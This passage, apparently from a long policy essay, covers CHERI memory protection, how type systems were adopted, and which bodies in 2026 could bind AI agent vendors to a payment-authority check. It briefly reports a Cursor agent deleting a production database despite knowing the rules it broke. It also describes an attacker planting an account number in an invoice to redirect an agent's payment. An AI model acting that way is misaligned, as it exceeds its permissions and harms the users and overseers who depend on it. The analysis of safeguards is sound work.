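A program also has to be unable to forge a capability. The hardware therefore keeps a hidden one-bit tag with each one, and ordinary instructions can't set it. If a program overwrites part of a capability with other data, the processor clears the tag, and any later attempt to use the capability fails. A program can make a new capability from an old one, but the new limits and permissions can never be wider:

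rights of the new capability ⊆ rights of the old one

This is the same subset rule that an agent specification needs for delegated rights, enforced here on every instruction.

On a 64-bit processor, a capability takes up 128 bits, twice as much as a plain address, plus a one-bit tag. The tags add one bit for every 128 bits of memory, or about 0.8 percent. The specification compresses the limits to save space, so the processor may have to round them up for a large area of memory. According to Watson and colleagues, C and C++ programs typically need few or no changes to run on CHERI. Stopping temporal errors takes extra work while the program runs, and chip makers have to give up some space on the chip.

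### CHERI's route to a RISC-V standard

CHERI is now going through a formal standards process to become part of RISC-V, an open instruction set. An instruction set is the list of operations that a processor offers to software, and anyone may build a chip that follows RISC-V. According to *CHERI is being standardised* (Moore, 2026), a new part of RISC-V needs compelling uses, hardware with supporting software, a formal specification, a simulator and a test suite. The IETF requires less for a Proposed Standard, which does not need to have been implemented.

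The process is running late. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* scheduled the text freeze for 15 June 2025 and final approval for 28 August. By the end of September, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*, the committee that reviews changes to the architecture had only just received an updated draft. In October it was still discussing how to organise and name the parts. The plan also listed one company, Codasip, as responsible for both the formal model and the tests, so both could contain the same misreading of the text.

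The review led to substantial changes. RISC-V International's *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1* reports that the group moved the numerical codes for the new instructions to a different range, so any chip or compiler built from the earlier draft would have to change. In late May 2026, LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) added most of the basic instructions from draft 0.9.8.2 to a widely used set of compiler tools. The specification was then marked "Stable", with a warning that anything could still change. In RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development*, stabilisation is the third of six stages, before freezing and ratification.

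Some companies did not wait for a shared standard. CHERIoT (2025) is a version of CHERI for the small processors in connected devices, and its developers published their own finished specification in November 2025. At that point there were two CHERIoT processor designs, one of them not yet officially released, and SCI Semiconductor was about to receive its first chips from the factory. The developers plan to rebuild version 2.0 on the common RISC-V base while keeping existing source code usable.

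Much of the other support for CHERI has come from suppliers and governments. *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* (Cox, 2026) reported in April that Codasip had agreed to sell its business in simpler RISC-V processors to concentrate on CHERI. The same month, Wind River (2026) announced a British government contract to adapt VxWorks, its operating system for industrial and safety-critical devices, to CHERI on RISC-V. These investments make CHERI easier to buy, but they are weak evidence that ordinary customers are asking for it.

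Ratification would not oblige any chip maker to include CHERI. *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (RISC-V International, 2026) says that the organisation can now submit its specifications for adoption as international standards. That would help governments to cite them, but someone would still have to make CHERI a condition of sale. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose security chips ship in Chromebooks, is adding CHERI to its next design as an option, so that existing users can keep their software unchanged. Intel also made memory protection optional on the 80286 so that existing software would still run, and for years most PC software ran without protection.

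A CHERI standard would also define how only one of the four remedies works. To compare a CHERI product with one written in a memory-safe language, a buyer would still need the neutral vocabulary that Watson and his co-authors proposed. In November 2025, *Progress of CHERI* (Watson, 2025) still presented universal strong memory safety, by any suitable technology, as a goal for the next 30 years.

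## How type systems were adopted

A processor with memory protection stops a faulty program while it is running. A type system catches some faults earlier, by checking the program before it starts. Programmers have to choose a language that includes this check, so nobody can build it into a chip and wait for software to use it. Five languages attracted programmers, or failed to, in quite different ways.

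### One rejected program

A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a decimal number or a piece of text. A type system is a set of rules about which operations a program may apply to which types. WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in browsers, is a useful example because its rules are short. A WebAssembly program keeps its values on a stack, and most instructions take values off the top or put new ones there.

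Suppose a payment program has to add a fee of 4 euros to a payment of 400, but its author has stored the payment as a decimal number and the fee as a whole number. In this variation on an example from Watt's *Formal WebAssembly*, the program has three instructions:

1. "f32.const 400" puts the decimal number 400 on the stack.
2. "i32.const 4" puts the whole number 4 on top of it.
3. "i32.add" takes two whole numbers off the stack and puts back their sum.

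The checker ignores the values and follows only the types:

[] → [f32] → [f32, i32] → rejected, because i32.add needs [i32, i32].

The browser then refuses to run the program. Without the check, the third instruction could read the bits that represent the decimal 400 as the whole number 1,137,180,672, and the total would come to 1,137,180,676 euros.

### One proof for every accepted program

A type system is sound if a program that passes the check can never commit a stated class of error when it runs. For WebAssembly, that class includes applying an instruction to values of the wrong type. Write *P* → *P*′ when one step of execution turns program *P* into *P*′. Soundness follows from two properties, which Watt calls preservation and progress:

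*P* has type *t* and *P* → *P*′ ⇒ *P*′ has type *t*

*P* has type *t* and has not finished ⇒ there is some *P*′ with *P* → *P*′

Progress means that an accepted program can take a step. Preservation means that what remains of the program after that step would also pass the check, so it can take another step, and so on for as long as it runs. The program never reaches "i32.add" with a decimal number on the stack, because WebAssembly's rules define no next step from there. It may still end in a trap, which is a controlled stop after an error such as division by zero.

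The proof covers every accepted program, including those nobody has written yet, because it checks each of WebAssembly's few hundred instructions, and every program is a combination of them. If each instruction behaves properly when its inputs have the right types, and the rules for combining instructions keep the types right, then every accepted program behaves properly too.

Sampling can't establish this result. Even a program that only adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. Those tests would cover only one program, and an attacker would look for another that the testers had left out. The proof applies no matter who wrote the program, so it suits browsers, which run code from strangers.

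The guarantee is narrow, though. If two account numbers have the same type, the checker won't detect that a program pays Bob instead of Alice. It also rejects some harmless programs, such as one with a type error in an addition that never runs. And the proof covers only the rules in the specification. A browser may still accept a bad program if its programmers misread a rule, so browser makers also need tests.

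### Ada and the Pentagon's mandate

The US Department of Defense created the programming language Ada in the 1970s. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council review requested by the department, reports a widely cited estimate that the department's systems used at least 450 languages and dialects at the time. Ada has a strict type system. A programmer can declare euros and account numbers as separate types, and the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) then rejects code that adds one to the other, even though both are whole numbers.

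Ada became an official standard in 1983, with a detailed specification in prose. The US government also tested compilers, using a test suite that included faulty programs a compiler had to reject. Compilers that passed received a certificate that lasted a year. *Validated Ada compilers* (Foreman, 1986) lists 64 compilers that held a certificate in October 1986, and notes that "Ada" was a registered trademark of the US government.

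In 1983, the US Department of Defense required Ada for all new mission-critical software, and in 1987 it extended the rule to most of its other software. Projects needed a waiver to use another language. On paper, this was about as strong as a purchasing requirement gets, since the department had written the standard, owned the trademark and controlled the funding.

Many projects used other languages anyway. The National Research Council reported that, as of 1994, Ada made up 33% of the department's mission-critical code in conventional languages, while C, which had never been on the department's list of approved languages, made up 22%. Some of that code was probably older than the rule, but the armed services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, and the Council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver policy. Other managers used Ada where it was not worthwhile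 because they feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them.

Noncompliance was easy to detect, since anyone who opens the source code can see what language it is in. But the Pentagon lacked officials with the knowledge and motivation to act. Senior offices far from the projects decided on waivers, and the Council found that these offices could not have judged the technical merits of all the requests if everyone who needed a waiver had requested one.

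The department had even less influence on everyone else. The first production-quality compilers came years after the language, and the Council described them as "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive". C compilers were much easier to build. The Council cited an estimate that Ada accounted for 2% of computer applications in the United States, mostly in defence and related fields such as aviation. The commercial software market had grown so large that a military requirement no longer determined what other programmers learned.

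The Council recommended keeping the requirement for warfighting software, where it thought Ada gave better quality at lower cost, and dropping it elsewhere. It also told the department to spend about 15 million dollars a year on Ada or give up the requirement. The committee included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products, and the Council admitted that its data on the benefits were incomplete. *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997) went further and ended the requirement for all software. Projects still had to consider Ada but no longer needed a waiver to choose another language.

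Ada compilers were still tested after the Pentagon's general mandate ended. When the Pentagon closed its Ada office in 1998, an association of Ada vendors took over validating compilers, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998). A former head of the office objected that the vendors were badly equipped to settle difficult questions about their own products. ISO (1999) then published an international standard for assessing Ada compilers, and reconfirmed it in 2026. Vendors evidently saw some value in the certificate even without the mandate, though only within a small market.

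### Java and Sun's licence

Sun Microsystems released Java in the mid-1990s so that one program could run on any operating system. A Java compiler produces bytecode, which is a set of instructions for a virtual machine. The virtual machine is a program that imitates the same simple computer on every real one. Before it runs downloaded bytecode, a component called the verifier checks the bytecode's types, much as a browser checks WebAssembly.

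Sun published a specification for Java, but it enforced compatibility through a licence. In March 1996, Microsoft agreed to pay 3.75 million dollars a year to use Java and promised to ship only versions that passed Sun's compatibility tests, which were mostly automated. Products that passed could carry the "Java Compatible" logo. According to Judge Schroeder (1999), writing for a US appeals court, Microsoft then added two keywords and three compiler directives that made some Windows features easier to use, and left out Sun's new interface for connecting Java to other code. Programs that used the additions could fail on other companies' virtual machines.

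Sun sued in October 1997. In March 1998, a court barred Microsoft from using the logo on products that failed the tests, and in November it ordered changes to the products themselves. Microsoft's compiler had a mode without the additions, and Microsoft argued that this satisfied the licence. The appeals court thought Sun would probably win this argument, partly because of the specification. The specification listed all of Java's keywords, reserved only two more, and stated the aim that all implementations would accept the same programs. Without such a document, Sun would have found it harder to show that an extra keyword breached the licence.

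The legal basis was less secure. The same appeals court lifted the November order in August 1999 because the lower court had not decided whether Microsoft had infringed a copyright or merely broken a contract. The lower court reinstated the order in January 2000 as a remedy for unfair competition, according to Directions on Microsoft (2000). That May, it dismissed the copyright claim, as Microsoft (2000) announced. The companies settled in 2001. Microsoft paid $20 million, permanently gave up the logo, and could keep shipping its old version of Java for seven years, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sun and Microsoft settle their dispute over Java*.

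Sun protected the name but did not get a compatible, up-to-date Java from Microsoft, which made the dominant operating system. A licence also binds only companies that want the owner's code or trademark. *Java by Microsoft?* (Bekker, 1999) reported a ruling that the November order did not stop Microsoft from developing its own version of Java independently. Many other companies did want Sun's code or trademark, and by the time of the settlement Sun counted 200 licensees and 2.5 million developers.

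The two companies did not fight over the type system. Microsoft had little to gain from weakening the verifier, since that would have exposed its own customers to malicious web pages. Java's type rules were also imperfect. Effective TypeScript's *The Seven Sources of Unsoundness in TypeScript* (2021) notes that two researchers found in 2016 that Java was unsound. The fault had been in the rules for source code since 2004, but the virtual machine makes further checks while a program runs, and Java's popularity did not suffer.

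### WebAssembly and the browser makers

Engineers from competing browser makers designed WebAssembly together, whereas Java came from one company, Sun. Browsers began to support WebAssembly in 2017, and W3C made it a Recommendation two years later. Its specification defines the type system and every instruction in mathematical rules.

To add a feature to WebAssembly, its backers must present mathematical rules, a prose description, an implementation in a reference interpreter (a simple program that runs WebAssembly without trying to be fast), and a set of tests. *Wasm SpecTec* (Breitner, Lindley and colleagues, 2023) attributes this strictness to past trouble with web languages. Several companies make browsers, and each browser may contain several ways of running the same program, some quick to start and others quick once started. Developers can't choose which browser a visitor uses, so they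 have to deal with any differences in how their program behaves.

A specification written as mathematical rules can still contain errors. Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, rewrote the draft rules for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The work took about 11,000 lines and exposed several errors. Watt's *Mechanising WebAssembly* gives two examples. The progress property, which requires that an accepted program either has finished or has a next step, had a trivial counterexample as stated in the draft. Exceptions also failed to propagate properly through some of the auxiliary instructions that the rules use to describe a running program. The designers corrected the specification, and Ahmed, Rossberg and colleagues report that the official version now has machine-verified proofs of soundness.

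These errors were in a document that experts had written carefully. Readers of a draft usually fill in the obvious meaning without noticing that it is missing, but a proof checker can't proceed without it. Watt also compared the behaviour of his verified interpreter with that of commercial engines by running the same generated programs through them.

Writing all four parts by hand was slow, and Breitner and colleagues blame this slowness for much of the delay to a long-awaited feature that lets programs do several things at once. They built SpecTec, a language for writing the rules once. Software then checks the rules for mistakes and generates the mathematics, the prose and an interpreter. An early version passed all 23,778 applicable official tests, which excluded those for a group of instructions it did not yet cover. *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024)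 reported that SpecTec also found ten errors in five proposals ready for the next version of the standard.

SpecTec generates everything from one source, so a wrong rule causes the same error in the prose and the interpreter. The group therefore still needs tests from another source.

*SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025) reports that the WebAssembly group voted in 2025 to write future editions of its specification in SpecTec. That September, WebAssembly (2025) announced version 3.0, the first edition written in SpecTec, and reported that most major browsers were already shipping it.

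Formal approval had little to do with the spread of WebAssembly. Rossberg (2025), in *Wasm 2.0 Completed*, writes that version 2.0 was finished in early 2022 and that all major implementations had been shipping it for even longer. W3C did not make it official until December 2024. No court or licence forced the browser makers to agree. A browser that ran programs differently would have broken websites for its users, and one that skipped the type check would have put them at risk. The incentives that keep vendors to a shared message format therefore also supported a safety rule.

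### TypeScript, unsound on purpose

Microsoft released TypeScript in 2012. It adds types to JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its compiler reports type errors and then removes the types, leaving ordinary JavaScript for the browser to run.

The check misses some simple mistakes. Effective TypeScript gives the example of a program that reads the fourth item from a list of three numbers. TypeScript treats the result as a number, but when the program runs, JavaScript returns "undefined". If the program then adds 4 to it, the result is "NaN", short for "not a number".

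The developers could have prevented this by rejecting such programs or requiring an extra check each time. TypeScript's *Soundness* explains that they wanted to support all existing JavaScript code, and gave up some soundness to keep the language simple and usable. TypeScript's published design goals list a sound type system as a non-goal. A company with a million lines of JavaScript can add types one file at a time and fix a few bugs on the first day. With a sound system, it might have had to rewrite much of its code before anything would run.

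Microsoft published a specification for early versions of TypeScript and then stopped maintaining it, but TypeScript still became one of the most widely used programming languages. Nobody enforces the specification, and nearly everyone who checks TypeScript code uses Microsoft's compiler, so in practice the compiler's behaviour defines the language. When Microsoft decided to move the compiler to a faster language, its developers translated the existing code instead of writing a new compiler from a specification.

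### Rust and its late specification

Rust reached version 1.0 in 2015. Its type system tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, so the compiler rejects a program that tries to use memory it has already given up. This prevents most of the memory-safety errors that Watson and his co-authors want the industry to eliminate, although programmers can bypass these rules in blocks marked "unsafe".

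Large companies were using Rust before it had an official specification. LWN's *Rust adopting Ferrocene Language Specification* describes the lack of one as a barrier for safety-conscious organisations and for people who wanted to write another Rust compiler. Everyone else could run the existing compiler to see how the language behaved.

Makers of safety-critical products can't rely on that alone. Before they use a compiler, they may have to qualify it by producing evidence that it works as it should. Ferrous Systems' *The Ferrocene Language Specification is here!* explains that qualification requires a description of how the compiler should behave. Ferrous Systems wrote one in 2022 with AdaCore, a company founded to support an Ada compiler.

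A product is usually changed to match its specification, but when this document, now called the FLS, disagreed with the compiler, its writers changed the document. It therefore couldn't be used to show that the compiler was wrong, in the way that a failed test vector shows that a payment server is wrong. An assessor could still use it to compare tests with a written description and to see what had changed from one version to the next.

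Others began to rely on the FLS to qualify their own tools, and in 2025 the Rust Project took it over. *Adopting the FLS* (TC, 2025) announced the move. TC wrote that the project had no immediate plans for big changes, which can be costly for companies that use the text for qualification. The older Rust Reference keeps its status, and the two documents will together form the official specification, according to the Rust Foundation's *Ferrous Systems Donates Ferrocene Language Specification to Rust Project*.

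### When a specification mattered

| Language | Specification | Tests | Who enforced it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Detailed standard in prose | Government suite, later run by vendors | US Defense Department, until 1997 | Strong in defence, rare elsewhere |
| Java | Detailed document from Sun | Sun's compatibility tests | Sun, by licence and trademark | Very wide use, but Microsoft left |
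| WebAssembly | Complete mathematical rules | Shared public suite | Browser makers, to keep websites working | All major browsers |
| TypeScript | None maintained | Microsoft's tests of its own compiler | Nobody | Very wide use |
| Rust | None at first, then a description of the compiler | The compiler's own tests | Nobody in general, assessors for safety-critical products | Wide use before the specification |

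TypeScript and Rust show that a language can spread without a formal specification. Ada suggests that an official specification isn't enough, even with a test suite and a powerful buyer. But Ada's specification was written in prose, and of these five languages only WebAssembly has a complete mathematical one. Standard ML is a better test of a mathematical specification. Its designers published a full formal definition in 1990 and several teams wrote compilers for it, but it remained mainly a language for universities and researchers.

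In these cases, a specification mattered where several vendors had to run the same code. WebAssembly fits this pattern best. Java also fits, since its main selling point was that programs would run on any vendor's virtual machine, and the specification helped Sun show that Microsoft's version broke that promise. Dozens of Ada compilers had to accept the same programs, and the vendors kept the tests going after the mandate ended. TypeScript fits too, because only one compiler defines what its types mean, so it had less need for a specification. Browsers run JavaScript, which has its own specification and shared test suite.

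Rust only partly fits this pattern. A second compiler would need a specification, as LWN pointed out, but the Ferrocene Language Specification (FLS) was written because assessors needed something to judge the first compiler against. So the pattern should be slightly broader. A specification matters when someone who doesn't control the main implementation has to match or judge it.

Five languages are too few to prove this, and causation may run the other way. The browser makers had agreed to cooperate on WebAssembly before its specification was finished, so their agreement may have been more a cause of the specification than a result of it. C also complicates the claim, because it spread to many vendors' compilers before it had an official standard in 1989, with a popular textbook serving as a rough specification. Differences between those compilers were one reason for writing the standard,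 so C shows that vendors can manage without one for years if their customers tolerate the incompatibilities.

An approval that one vendor's agent issues and another vendor's payment server redeems is like a WebAssembly program, because both products must interpret it the same way. A vendor that handles the whole payment alone is closer to Microsoft with TypeScript, because it can let its own code define the rules until a bank, an insurer or an assessor wants to know what the product is supposed to do.

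The incentives for adopting a payment check are less encouraging. Programmers chose TypeScript because it found their own bugs, and browser makers check WebAssembly to protect their own users. With Ada, the Pentagon expected savings across all its systems over many years, but each project manager had to deal with the expensive compiler right away. The problem is worse for a payment check, because most of the losses it prevents would fall on people outside the vendor.

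## Who could bind agent vendors in 2026

Someone other than the vendor therefore has to impose a loss on vendors that leave out a payment check. That party must be able to detect the missing check, have the power to impose the loss, and want to do so. By the end of 2026, many organisations had published rules or guidance for agents, but few met all three conditions for any rule about authority. European banks came closest to meeting them all, under a law that predates today's AI agents.

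### How rivals came to share MCP

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. OpenAI, a direct competitor, announced support in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft adopted the format that same spring, although no law or gatekeeper required any of the three to do so.

If five agents each need their own connector for each of 200 tools, developers have to write 1,000 connectors. With a shared format such as MCP, they write 205 implementations, one for each product. Developers had written many MCP servers by the time OpenAI adopted MCP, so OpenAI could offer those servers to its customers. To promote a rival format, OpenAI would have had to persuade those developers to rewrite their servers.

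Competitors still had reason to be cautious, because Anthropic could have changed MCP to suit its own products. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. *A2A Joins AAIF* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the foundation claimed more than 250 members by August 2026, up from fewer than 40 at its launch. The foundation's backers include Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

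A2A took a similar route. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation, and in August 2025 IBM merged a competing protocol into it. A year later, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, including direct competitors. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) gave the same round number in April.

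Vendors' dependence on a format is better evidence that it binds them than a list of backers, because a company can endorse a format without building anything. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard way for its phone assistant, Celia, to pass tasks to agents inside apps. A developer who wants Celia to use an app's agent therefore has to support A2A. The pressure is much lower elsewhere. Few of the companies in API Evangelist's survey had published an agent card, so most evidently lose little by ignoring the format.

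### Two breaking revisions

Both formats changed in 2026 in ways that broke existing software, which put their hold on vendors to the test.

Under the November 2025 version of MCP, an agent's software first sent an "initialize" request to agree on a version and on what each side could do. The server could then open a session and return an identifier that the software had to include in every later request. If a service ran on ten machines and a request reached one that had no record of the session, the request failed. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the July 2026 version drops the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries its own version number and details, so any of the ten machines can answer it.

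A2A 1.0 renamed its methods ("message/send" became "SendMessage") and removed the "kind" label by which older programs recognised the parts of a message. Ghumare notes that the project's libraries include a compatibility mode for version 0.3.

If vendors rewrite their software to keep up with changes to a specification, they presumably expect to lose more by abandoning it. But the evidence is still thin, because the MCP revision was only a few months old at the end of 2026 and a compatibility mode lets A2A vendors put off the decision.

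### Message formats without authority rules

Pressure on agent vendors to share a format has not led them to adopt a shared payment check. Two agents can exchange tasks even if neither runs such a check, so a vendor that leaves it out loses no connections.

MCP's July revision more clearly leaves one part of the check to each vendor. Any of a payment service's machines can now process a request by itself, so the service has to build its own shared record of used approvals to avoid paying twice on the same one.

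The same revision does allow for authority rules through extensions, which it formalises as optional additions with their own version numbers. A group could write "one approval for one payment" as an extension without persuading the maintainers to add it to MCP's core. But a vendor could leave the extension out and still exchange every core message, so the extension would have none of MCP's own binding force.

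The Agentic AI Foundation could bind vendors by testing products and licensing a mark. The Linux Foundation already runs a similar program for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many computers. Vendors may call a product "Certified Kubernetes" only if it passes a public test suite. A mark for agents could require products to pass the payment tests, and buyers could then ask for the mark.

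The foundation's weak point is that it has little motive to require the check, because its members include the companies that would have to pay for it. The foundation promises that no single participant will control its governance, which reassures competitors who share a format. But this also means that no member can impose a costly safety rule on the others the way Google imposed its rules on certificate authorities.

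The foundation hosts agentgateway, a program that manages policy between agents and the systems they use. A firm can install it, but that doesn't oblige any agent vendor to send its payments through it.

### The sponsors of boundary specifications

AARM has a larger organization behind it than most specifications of this kind. In April 2026 Vanta, which sells compliance software, contributed AARM to the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Cloud Security Alliance launched for AI security. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) names Errico as chair of the working group. More security companies joined the foundation in August, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026).

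Such companies have a commercial reason to support AARM, since a specification for security products helps customers justify buying those products. This interest doesn't give them any power over the companies that make agents.

Customers often don't need a standard that binds the agent vendor, because they can put one company's check around another company's agent. That fails when the agent runs inside its vendor's own service, as Salesforce's and ServiceNow's agents do. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author co-leads the AARM group, the check then has to run on the vendor's side. Customers of hosted agents therefore most need a standard that binds the vendor, and they have the least opportunity to inspect the check themselves.

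Some vendors have added ways to block an agent's actions without any standard. The newsletter Resilient Cyber lists six coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, whose makers all added hooks that can stop an action before it takes effect. A hook does nothing until somebody writes a policy for it. Customers of these tools notice failures quickly. In one incident the newsletter describes, a Cursor agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, although it could list the safety rules it had broken. Vendors seem to act sooner when their own customers bear the loss, which is encouraging for coding tools but less so for payments, where much of the harm may fall on others.

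The Cloud Security Alliance may gain some power through certification. In June 2026 it announced a designation for providers that have "demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". If large buyers required the designation, it could work like the Wi-Fi mark. It would help Alice's customer only if it required exact tests at the authority boundary. Even then, the broad wording could lead buyers to infer more than those tests could show. Resilient Cyber reports that some products already conform to AARM, but two of them could give opposite verdicts on the same email because AARM lets vendors choose their own measure of intent.

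Microsoft has more direct power because other companies sell agents through its marketplace. It could exclude agents that don't follow its Agent Control Specification, much as Chrome excludes certificates. Competitors would reasonably object to Microsoft enforcing rules it wrote while selling its own agents, but Google was in a similar position when it judged Entrust.

OWASP has no marketplace, but others can give its documents force. Earlier versions of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, cited OWASP's guidance as an example of good secure coding practice, and card networks enforced PCI DSS through their contracts. OWASP's Agent Control Standard could gain force the same way if a card network or a large buyer cited it.

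The individual Internet-Drafts on agent authority, such as Vandoulas's AIDP, are much further from binding anyone. The IETF does not endorse a draft by publishing it, and a draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. Before a draft could become an IETF standard, its author would normally have to persuade a working group to adopt it and then win broad agreement on the text.

### Certification backed by insurance

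The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, created a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025, based on insurers' interest in preventing losses. To be certified, a vendor must pass an audit and technical tests of its agent. It can then seek insurance against losses the agent causes. The standard has requirements for security, safety and reliability, among other areas, including limits on unsafe tool calls.

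This arrangement can satisfy all three conditions for the vendors that take part. Testers can look for missing checks before the insurer sells a policy, and claims will expose some that they overlooked. The insurer can then raise its price or refuse cover. But "unsafe" needs a precise definition, as does "proper" in MCP's language on access controls. An auditor will learn much more by testing whether the payment server rejects an expired approval than by accepting a written procedure for tool calls.

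Insurers also price only the losses that lead to claims. Suppose a missing check causes 100,000 euros of harm a year, but the people harmed claim only 20,000 because most of the losses are too small to pursue. An insurer that predicts claims perfectly will reduce the premium by at most about 20,000 euros if the vendor adds the check. If the check costs 50,000 euros a year, the vendor will leave it out and pay the higher premium, although the check would prevent twice as much harm as it costs. A customer that refuses to buy from uncertified vendors could change that decision. Without such customers, a vendor can also go without the certificate and the insurance.

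### Card networks and banks

A purchase by an agent may involve several formats. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders ingredients for a restaurant. The agent uses A2A to get prices and delivery terms from suppliers' agents, MCP to read the restaurant's stock records, UCP for the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to authorise the payment. Google Cloud and PayPal are using AP2 to extend A2A to commerce.

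AP2 comes closer than MCP or A2A to a rule about authority. In the version Google published in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate" that either approves an exact basket of goods or sets limits in advance on what the agent may buy. A mandate for an exact basket resembles the owner's approval for Alice's invoice. An advance mandate leaves more to interpretation, since a limit such as "running shoes under 100 euros" requires someone to decide what counts as a running shoe.

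In 2025, Visa and Mastercard also introduced programmes for purchases by agents. Mastercard gives a registered agent a token to use in place of the card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check a signature to verify that a request comes from an agent Visa has approved. Both help a shop distinguish a known agent from an anonymous program, but a known agent can still buy the wrong thing.

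The card networks' most useful power is deciding who pays for a disputed purchase. In October 2015, the large American networks moved the cost of certain counterfeit-card fraud to whichever bank or shop had not adopted chip technology. No law required the chips, but a shop with an old terminal now risked paying for fraud that banks had previously covered.

They could do something similar with agents by making whoever accepted a purchase without a valid mandate pay for it. Shops would then demand mandates, and an agent vendor that couldn't supply them would lose sales. Cardholders would detect violations, because they complain about purchases they didn't want. A vendor could still create false mandates, as websites once sent false P3P codes, but it couldn't easily do so if the cardholder had to sign with a key on their own phone.

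The firm pays Alice's invoice by bank transfer, so card rules don't cover it, but in the European Union, a law does. For online payments, the second Payment Services Directive and its technical rules generally require the bank to link the customer's authentication to a specific amount and payee. If either changes, the authentication becomes invalid. This rule has applied to banks since September 2019 and is very close to "one approval for one action".

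The rule meets the three conditions unusually well. The bank receives the authentication with the payment order, so it can compare the two and refuse the order if they differ. It also has a strong motive to do so, because it normally has to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise. An agent vendor can't avoid the rule by leaving out its own check, because the bank still holds the money.

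However, the owner then has to approve each payment, which removes much of the benefit of an agent. The law allows exceptions, for instance for payees the customer has listed as trusted and for some secure corporate systems. An owner who wants the agent to pay unattended will look for such an exception. A check by the vendor matters most for these payments, because the bank no longer asks the owner about each one.

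### What NIST has published

NIST has expertise and the industry's attention, but it can't punish a vendor. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised guidelines in the months ahead. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* interprets the emphasis on industry as a sign that NIST intends to coordinate vendors without giving them orders.

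NIST's early questions were the right ones for a payment check. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to give it only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

The first answers relied largely on existing identity standards. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, criticised the common practice of giving an agent its user's password, because a bank then can't tell whether the user or the agent acted. It recommended narrow credentials and pointed to work on Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry a permission's limits along a chain of agents so that the permission narrows as they delegate it. It also warned that users who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without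 reading them.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) came out in October and lists ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for agents with their own identities, minimal and revocable access, records that an agent can't alter, and deterministic access decisions. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. These principles are close to the invariants at the authority boundary, but a tester can't tell from them which verdict to expect for a payment at 22:00:00 on Thursday. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't satisfy every tenet. It plans demonstrations with commercial products and a practice guide with example implementations.

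Another October document shows how easily guidance can miss the payment check. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices address "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that an unauthorised financial transaction can qualify, so an agent that pays Bob without any prompting may cause a control incident. But an action that an attacker caused doesn't count as uninstructed, which excludes a payment the agent makes because someone planted Bob's account number in an invoice.

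Parnes (2026) complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. The complaint is partly fair for a customer who wants protection from a deployed agent, but the three agencies wrote the document mainly for another purpose. NIST's next draft on advanced AI, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about how much AI systems increase what people can do, so it doesn't include the missing rule either.

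NIST's documents can become binding when a powerful buyer requires them in its contracts. The Pentagon, for example, did this with SP 800-171, a NIST security publication, for suppliers that handle certain sensitive information. For years it relied heavily on suppliers' own claims of compliance, and many suppliers did not meet the requirements. In November 2025 it began phasing in a certification programme that requires outside assessments for some contracts. Federal agencies could also make a NIST document on agents a contract requirement, and they would save time by requiring outside tests from the start.

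### European standards arrive late

Unlike NIST, the EU can bind agent vendors. Under the AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system and breaches its main duties faces fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover (for most companies, whichever is higher). Harmonised standards are supposed to set out how providers can meet those duties, and the European Commission originally asked for them by April 2025.

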